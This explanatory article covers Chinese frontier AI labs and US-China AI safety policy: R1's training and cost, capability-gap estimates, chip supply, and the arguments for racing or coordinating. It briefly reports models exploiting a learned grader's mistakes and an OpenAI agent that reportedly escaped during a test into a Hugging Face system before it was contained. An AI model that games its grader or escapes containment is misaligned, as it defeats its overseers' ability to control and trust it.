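# Chinese frontier AI labs and international AI safety policy since 2025

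## What was in place when DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025?

China and the United States build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. International AI safety policy consists of the declarations, government talks, company pledges and technical standards that states and developers use to limit the harm such models could do through misuse, accident or loss of human control. China took part from the first large AI safety summit, in 2023, but participants in the debate mostly treated Chinese companies as followers of American ones. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American models and that anyone could download for free. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before.

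### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. As newer models raise that level, a frontier model can stop being one within a year.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, introduced the best-known early example, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI hid o1's steps from users, whereas DeepSeek showed them R1's. The review *Reasoning Revealed* noted this difference when a preview version of R1 appeared that autumn.

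Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model because its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, are public. DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", but it did not release the training data, so "open-weight" is more accurate.

Official talks between governments are called Track 1 dialogue. In unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue, scholars, former officials and company staff meet without the power to commit a state to anything, so they can often go into more detail. Both kinds took place in the same week of May 2024. Officials met in Geneva, while American and Chinese specialists held a longer-running exchange in Thailand, which DefenseScoop previewed in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

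The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, in the sense of preventing accidents and loss of control, and security, in the sense of protecting the state, networks or social order from threats. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy roughly every five years. Its decision called for a 人工智能安全监管制度. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translates this as an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", while Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) translates it as an "AI security supervision system". An English reader could take the first to mean a plan to test dangerous technology and the second to mean a plan to police it.

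Context partly clarifies the clause's meaning. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, noted that the party's own English version uses "safety", and that the clause appears in a passage on public security, near food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief. A separate section covers content produced by generative AI. Sheehan concluded that the clause concerned large-scale threats to the public, though it remained unclear which ones. But the broader sense was equally current in 2024. In February, TC260, the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity, published a document on testing generative AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), it concentrates on matters such as discrimination and violations of "core socialist values", the party's official creed. In September the same committee issued a framework that raises the possibility of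 AI trying "to compete with humans for control". The committee had used *anquan* for both censorship and machine takeover within seven months, so translating the word into English always requires judging what the writer meant.

### The Chinese developers

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had helped set up. The company described itself as devoted to research, with no immediate commercial plans. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops the Qwen family of models. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models, and Baidu, the search-engine company, makes the Ernie models. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up with roots in Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and now calls itself Z.ai. Moonshot, another Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi chatbot and models. MiniMax, a start-up in Shanghai, builds models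 for text, speech and video.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute whose staff both train models and study their dangers. Sheehan counted it among the Chinese institutions producing the most technical research on AI safety. At the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held annually in Shanghai, the laboratory's new director, Zhou Bowen, argued that AI research urgently needed rebalancing towards safety.

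Chinese leaders saw these developers as followers, which encouraged outsiders to do the same. According to Sheehan, the leaders were "acutely concerned" about falling further behind the United States, and Chinese policy advisers liked to repeat a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The order of releases also encouraged this view, since ChatGPT came before its Chinese counterparts and o1 before R1.

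US and allied export controls also restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. In November 2024, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, defended them as a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight limits on a narrow range of goods. He credited the policy with protecting national security and enhancing America's "innovation edge" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Anyone who accepted that reasoning would have expected the US to keep its lead.

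China also seemed to be behind in safety work. The American and British governments had founded AI safety institutes to test frontier models. China had no national equivalent, although Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local body. Concordia AI counted about 18 technical safety papers a month from Chinese universities in 2024, up from seven a month the year before, but Sheehan found that the leading Chinese companies published relatively little. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the 16 companies that made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

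This was decent evidence about who tended to be first, but it did not measure how far behind the Chinese models were. People used it to form a looser belief about the size of that gap.

### What governments had agreed by the end of 2024

China's participation in multilateral AI safety dates from the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed a declaration there, which the UK government published. *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023) recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, whether through intentional misuse or failures to keep a model aligned with what people want. It singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern.

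The commitments are much weaker than the warning. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies" suited to their own circumstances and laws. They said that developers of frontier models bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety testing. No government took on a new legal duty, and no one was assigned to check what the governments did.

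China may have signed for either or both of two reasons, and the signature alone does not show which. One is that the declaration did not contradict what Beijing had been saying. A few weeks earlier, President Xi Jinping had introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative with a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan pointed to the other reason, which is that Chinese officials had often worried that others would shut them out of international rule-making, and signing kept them involved.

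Biden and Xi met that month at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that experts from the two governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first official US-China dialogue on AI. The two governments did not hold another for two years.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described the discussion as "candid and constructive" and said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, called for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and recorded a stern protest against American "restrictions and pressure". Both sides accepted that AI brings opportunities and risks, and both reaffirmed what their presidents had agreed. Geopolitechs concluded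 that the talks produced "no agreement or material outcome".

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the American delegation brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese delegation brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The official summaries partly support this account. A Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side, but the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator also sent people.

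In a commentary on the meeting, Geopolitechs reported that most of the Chinese specialists cared more about China's right to develop AI, and about how far American sanctions would go, than about the risks on the American agenda. Some also believed that China was ahead on regulation and that the United States therefore had little standing to lecture. Chinese companies already had legal duties on watermarking, training data and safety evaluation, while the United States relied on voluntary promises and an executive order that might not survive the next election. Singer writes that a "chips for safety" trade, in which the United States would relax its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024. Without that trade, the American side had little to offer that the Chinese side wanted from the meeting.

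At the UN General Assembly, China co-sponsored an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity. On 16 November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and reached the two governments' only specific agreement in this period. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says both men accepted "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) contains the same wording.

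The two versions differ outside that sentence. The White House reported that the leaders also saw a need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and that they stressed prudence in developing military AI. The Chinese ministry mentioned international cooperation and "AI for good for all", but not AI safety or military AI in general. The agreement therefore consists of one matching sentence in two separate summaries, with no definition of human control and no means of verification.

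Sullivan told reporters that it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement, that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and that "you need to start somewhere". He had no assurance that Donald Trump, who was to take office two months later, would carry the agreement forward. When a reporter reminded him that China had recently refused to sign a document from Seoul on the same point, he would not explain the change and left reporters "to fill in the gaps". Concordia AI later wrote in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the May meeting in Geneva "produced" the November agreement in Lima, which the order of events allows but Sullivan did not confirm.

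### The release of R1

R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. DeepSeek (2025) described its performance in mathematics, code and reasoning as "on par with OpenAI-o1". The company published the weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It also allowed distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and released six smaller models it had made from R1 this way. People could also use R1 without running it themselves, either free through a website and app or for $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output.

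Specialists had some warning of R1, because DeepSeek had put a preview of it online in November 2024. The preview did about as well as OpenAI's preview of o1 on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. Investors paid little attention until the last week of January, when the DeepSeek app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store and reports spread that the company had trained its models for a small fraction of what American firms were spending.

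On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, fell by 17 per cent. The fall erased $589 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. The previous record, also Nvidia's, was about $279 billion. AP's *Tech stocks tank as Chinese competitor threatens to upend the AI frenzy* (2025) recorded a 3.1 per cent fall in the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, but most American stocks rose that day. Investors were doubting that AI developers would need so many expensive chips, not betting on a general Chinese victory.

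The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled Americans in 1957. Trump told House Republicans in Miami on Monday, January 27, that the news was positive if it was accurate, because it would mean getting the same result for less money. He also called it a "wakeup call for our industries", according to the Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025). Barchart's *Why Nvidia Stock Suffered the Largest-Ever Single-Day Loss in History* quotes him as saying, "We always have the ideas. We're always first." The evidence that week did not contradict him, since DeepSeek had announced only that it had matched a four-month-old American model.

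Other governments first examined how the app handled its users' data. Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January and two days later ordered it to block the chatbot. In Washington the National Security Council opened a review of the company, and the US Navy told its members not to use the app. Trump had already signalled tighter controls on chips on his first day in office, when he signed an order to "identify and eliminate loopholes in existing export controls".

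## How close are Chinese labs to the frontier?

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones on the broader measures. They look closer on well-known public tests and further behind on long tasks and unpublished problems. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1, so the gap has changed less than the headlines since then suggest. Chinese developers have stayed this close with much less computing power, and R1 is a well-documented example of how they have done it.

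### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a method that depends on problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model it had trained to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning, which makes a model's well-rewarded outputs more likely. The first result was R1-Zero, an experimental model that was given no worked solutions to imitate during this stage.

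Each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic, which made 512 answers in all.
2. A program rewarded each answer if it was correct. For mathematics it compared the final result with the known one, and for coding it ran the model's code on test cases. A smaller check rewarded answers that kept the reasoning and the final result in separate, marked parts.
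3. The program compared each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question.
4. Training adjusted the parameters so that answers above their group's average became more likely and those below it less likely.

The comparison in the third step produces a number called the advantage. For answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, in a group of *G* answers, it is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

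$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose there are four answers and the first and last are right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. If only one of the four were right, its advantage would be about +1.7 and that of the others about −0.6, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. When all the answers are right, or all are wrong, no reward differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

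Two limits keep each update small. One caps the effect of any change in an answer's probability, and the other penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, which the developers replaced every 400 steps.

The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will receive. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for the second model and saves memory and computation. Guo and colleagues also chose not to use a neural network to grade the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes.

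On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training. It reached 86.7 per cent when the developers took its most common answer from many attempts at each problem. Its answers grew much longer during training, and it increasingly reviewed its own work, although the developers had not shown it how.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the developers started again from V3-Base, using a few thousand readable examples and a round of reinforcement learning. They then trained on about 800,000 examples. Three-quarters of these were reasoning problems, for which they kept only correct answers. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. These steps raised the AIME score only to 79.8 per cent, so R1-Zero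 already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability. The later stages mostly improved writing and instruction-following.

R1 was not "on par" with o1 on every test. It scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME mathematics exam against o1's 79.2, and the two had similar ratings in competitive programming. But o1 led by 75.7 per cent to 71.5 on graduate-level science questions, and by 47.0 to 30.1 on short factual questions. Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China.

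### What R1 cost

The reports that helped set off the January 2025 sell-off mixed up three different amounts.

The smallest figure is the cost of turning the base model into R1. Guo and colleagues put it at $294,000, for 147,000 hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and preparing examples took the remaining 5,000. The two training runs used 512 chips for a little under 12 days in total.

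The second is the cost of the final training run for V3, the base model, which DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report put at about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at the same rental rate. Training R1 therefore added only about 5 per cent to that cost.

The third is the company's total spending, including chips, salaries, electricity and failed experiments. Neither published figure covers this. The V3 report explicitly excludes earlier research, and the $294,000 excludes trial runs on a smaller model, for which the R1 team used older A100 chips. Some people compared the $5.6 million, which covers one training run, with an American company's annual budget, which covers the whole business. DeepSeek's figures are good evidence that its methods were efficient, but they do not show that a newcomer could have produced R1 for $6 million.

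### Where the newest models stand

As of mid-November 2026, the newest general model on DeepSeek's release list was V4.1-Flash-1017, released on 17 October (DeepSeek, 2026). The original V4.1-Flash, released in September, has 552 billion parameters. It costs $0.60 per million output tokens at off-peak times, compared with $2.19 for R1, according to Franzen (2026) in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*. Osawa, in *DeepSeek's Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*, judges that the October update brought the model closer to frontier models.

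Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. As of June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking tasks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max has more than two trillion parameters, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), though parameter count alone is a poor guide to ability. The leading American models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

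The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI's newer comparison, which covers only the period since January 2026, found an average lag of four months. It compares open-weight models with closed ones regardless of country, so it measures the gap between the countries only indirectly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also found a four-month lag when it looked specifically at Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

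The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, found a longer lag. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). This estimate predates the releases of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measures hacking ability only, found in July that leading open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's newest result, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), was published on 8 December. It found that Moonshot's October model did about as well on three simulated computer networks as a model Anthropic had released in June. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly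 held" while the abilities of openly available models had risen.

### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI tested the same model and got eight months. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests, as a selection of CAISI's scores shows:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
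| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

In the first four rows, the models are at most seven percentage points apart. Both score so close to the maximum on the mathematics tests that any difference in ability would hardly show. In the last three rows, the gap is more than 30 points.

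CAISI put its results on a single scale using a method from school examinations. The method assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the probability that a model solves a task depends on how far its ability exceeds the task's difficulty. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten.

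CAISI is an American government body with an interest in an American lead, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. The weighting is a more serious concern. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, so for V4 Pro the single puzzle test and the single hacking test each counted as much as three mathematics tests combined. The gap is smaller for a user who mainly wants mathematics.

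Models can also score higher on public tests because they have trained on the same problems or similar ones, even when developers aren't cheating. Guo and colleagues removed about six million texts from their mathematics data because they overlapped with test questions, but warned that reworded versions might have remained. V4 Pro may have done worse on PortBench and CAISI's set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles partly because the first is private and the second is mostly private. That cannot be the whole reason, because V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which come from a public platform.

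The largest disagreement was over Kimi K3 in July 2026. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and similar interfaces. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after the release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 never took full control of a program in 41 attempts, while the best models did so in about 20.

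Both results can be right, since the voters judged quick pieces of visible work and the institutes measured long, technical operations. But only the Arena result supports a headline about an erased lead. Even in the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In September, results for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also varied by source. The company's tests showed it ahead of some leading American models, but the early outside evidence that Franzen saw suggested good value for money and no clear lead.

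Some estimates measure the gap in scores rather than time. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Converting that to months requires knowing how fast the score was rising, and even then the result is rough. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the recent eight-point gap between open and closed models would equal about seven months, but Epoch's direct count was four months. The two figures can differ because the top score rises in jumps, and just after a jump a follower can be many points behind a model that is only a few months old.

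All these comparisons leave out models that outsiders cannot use. CAISI's trend covers publicly released models, but in April 2026 Anthropic was offering its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. Chinese developers also have unfinished models. In September, 凤凰网 relayed a report that DeepSeek was training one with two trillion parameters. American companies have more computing power for developing such models, so the gap between the two countries' non-public models is probably larger than the gap between their public ones, though no published test can confirm this.

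### Chips and computing power

The gap in computing power is far larger than the gap in test scores. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines this unit as a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch calculated that Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has well over a million H100-equivalents. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028.

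The 7 per cent figure compares only two buildings, and Chinese developers also have Nvidia chips, as R1's training showed. Production figures give a better idea of what China can make for itself. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives an overall gap in computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, so Nvidia's growing advantage per gigabyte would offset much of Huawei's progress on memory.

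Chinese chips are also better suited to inference, which means running a finished model for users, than to training a new model, which keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that developers used Huawei's Ascend chips in June 2026 to refine an existing DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI attributes the difficulty to unreliable and poorly documented software as well as the hardware. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

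DeepSeek has made its most visible progress in inference. On 1 December it published the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The company said the chips were already handling large volumes of users' requests. In a two-hour sample, half the replies began within 277 milliseconds, although the average request was about 98,000 tokens long (Faisal, *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, 2026). These are DeepSeek's own numbers, but anyone with the same chips can now run the code and compare results.

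Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that the two companies work together because DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs and Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove that its chips work. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Even then, DeepSeek might not be able to train its largest models on Huawei chips. The food-delivery company Meituan has claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible. Among the Chinese models that 凤凰网 listed in September, none of those above two trillion parameters was advertised by its developer as trained on domestic chips.

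### How a lab short of chips stays months behind

A large shortage of computing power produces a much smaller delay, because the resources behind frontier models grow exponentially. "Effective" computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that run on them. If the leader's effective computing power grows by a factor *g* every year, a follower with 1/*k* of it reaches any given level log *k* / log *g* years later. As an illustration, if *g* is 10, a lab with a quarter of the leader's effective computing power is about seven months behind, one with a tenth is a year behind, and one with a hundredth is two years behind.

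On that assumption, a developer that relied entirely on its share of Huawei's output would be years behind. The observed lag is shorter, partly because Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips and partly because one model needs only a small share of a country's chip supply. Horinger alone has around 160 times the theoretical peak speed of the 512 chips that trained R1.

Catching up to the frontier also costs less than advancing it. OpenAI had to find out whether long chains of reasoning were worth the expense, but once o1 was public, its competitors knew they were. DeepSeek then published R1's recipe, including how many answers the model generated per question during training, which spared other labs much trial and error. Some Chinese developers may have saved more by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation that American companies regard as copying.

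Better methods can also substitute for chips. DeepSeek released the final version of V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, in August 2026. Four weeks later, V4.1-Flash overtook it on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with about a third of the parameters and at roughly a quarter of the price per token, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). American labs also find such improvements and have more chips to apply them to, so efficiency helps Chinese labs keep pace but does not necessarily put them in the lead.

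The chip shortage probably hurts most where training is slow. R1's developers did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long, so R1 improved little on V3 in that area. Long tasks are still a weakness. Clark reports that AISI's estimate of the lag grew somewhat when AISI moved from short hacking exercises to long simulated attacks. A lab with more chips can run more of these slow attempts at once, so the shortage would help explain why Kimi K3 could win votes for its web pages in July but still stop halfway through a simulated attack on a network.

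## Did competitive Chinese models strengthen the case for racing or for coordinating?

Competitive Chinese models strengthened parts of both cases. With Chinese labs only four to eight months behind, the United States could lose its lead if it held back alone, and its restraint would not stop dangerous models from appearing elsewhere. Within days of R1's release, supporters of lighter regulation and supporters of tighter chip controls were both citing it. American policy turned towards safety in 2026, mainly because of an American model rather than Chinese competition.

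### The racing argument

The case for racing has three premises:

1. Chinese developers are close enough to overtake American ones.
2. The country that leads in AI sets the terms for others and gains lasting economic and military advantages.
3. Restraint slows only the country that practises it.

If all three hold, any American safety rule that costs time helps China take the lead.

Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after R1 came out. He told the other leaders he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He alluded to China when he warned about authoritarian regimes that export cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment. But much of his case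 against regulation had nothing to do with China. He argued that heavy rules could kill a young industry and that large companies may ask for safety rules to protect their own position. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said DeepSeek's R1 showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so Sacks was defending a decision already made.

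By July 2025 racing was official US policy. The White House's *AI Action Plan* opens by saying the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. The same opening passage, quoted in Asia Times, makes a comparison with the space race. The plan groups more than 90 federal actions under three headings, which *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

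Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, that R1 showed China was about to overtake the United States. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He thought DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, was about a factor of two short of American models from a year earlier, so a training cost one-eighth of theirs would have been normal. He did consider it new that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving. That supports the claim that China is close, but not that it is about to pass the United States. American models have led Epoch AI's index throughout.

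Supporters of racing also disagree about what the leader would win. For Sacks, victory means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell American chips widely, even to China. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and thought it could make a temporary lead last by helping to build its own successors. On that view, the United States should withhold chips from China. If China obtained millions of them, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China did not get them, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a time. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that other futures are possible.

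Experience since 2025 is some evidence that leads don't last. DeepSeek matched o1 within four months, and Chinese labs have mostly stayed only months behind since. But people did most of the research in that period. If AI models take over much of it, a lead of a few months could start to grow by itself.

China may not be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, does not mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for it, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power as a state-led AGI project would require. This is good evidence about Beijing's priorities, but it only slightly weakens the argument for racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build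 AGI, and a Chinese model would be no less capable if the state had wanted it only for factories.

The longer a developer holds back, the more of its lead it loses. A 30-day review before release would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of four to eight months, and only if the developer stopped all other work during the review. A one-sided pause of a year would use up the whole lead. The racing argument is therefore a weak objection to short tests, though a serious one to long pauses. Chinese developers are also regulated, and already had legal duties on safety evaluation in 2024.

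### The coordinating argument

On 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang answered a question about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver won't feel safe accelerating without working brakes. He warned that if countries fell into "disorderly competition", it would become a "gray rhino", a large and visible danger that people neglect. He wanted the United Nations to play the central role, as it had in nuclear safety and biosecurity. The official summary, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), contains no reference to DeepSeek and no specific limit on any model.

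The argument for coordinating is that neither the United States nor China can stop the other from building advanced AI, and that the worst accidents and misuse would cross borders. Each country is therefore exposed to the other's weakest safeguards, and both would gain from limits that apply to both.

DeepSeek built R1 under American export controls, which supports the starting point of the case for coordinating. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a runner-up in a 2026 essay contest, concludes from R1 that neither country can keep a lasting monopoly. But most supporters of chip controls want to delay a rival, and controls could do that even if they can't stop one.

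The claim that AI risks cross borders is strongest for misuse. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, relay the example of a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing, which would affect the whole world much as COVID did. A terrorist could also use either country's models to help make a biological weapon. There is also at least one small case of an accident. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test into a system run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and responders contained it with help from an open model made by Zhipu.

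The United States and China could both gain from limits on a shared risk, but that doesn't mean they agree about the risk or could trust each other to keep the limits. The mismatch at the Geneva meeting persists in unofficial talks, where American experts concentrate on catastrophes and loss of control while Chinese participants mostly raise chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Checking compliance is even harder than agreeing, because inspectors who could examine a model's parameters and training data could also steal them. Without inspection, though, a promise to comply gives the other side little assurance.

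Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that describing AI development as a race is itself harmful. In Xiao's view, it hides how much AI depends on cross-border supply chains and research, rewards speed so that developers share less about risks, and leads each government to read the other's precautions as hostile moves. Xiao also warns that when trust is low, officials might mistake a malfunction for an attack and have little time to check.

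One anecdote supports her. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the American plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The anecdote shows real political harm, but not how much. An article from Tsinghua CISS (2025) describes the opposite weakness, that experts at conference after conference identify shared risks and sign declarations, but competition resumes as soon as the panels end.

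### Lead first, then negotiate

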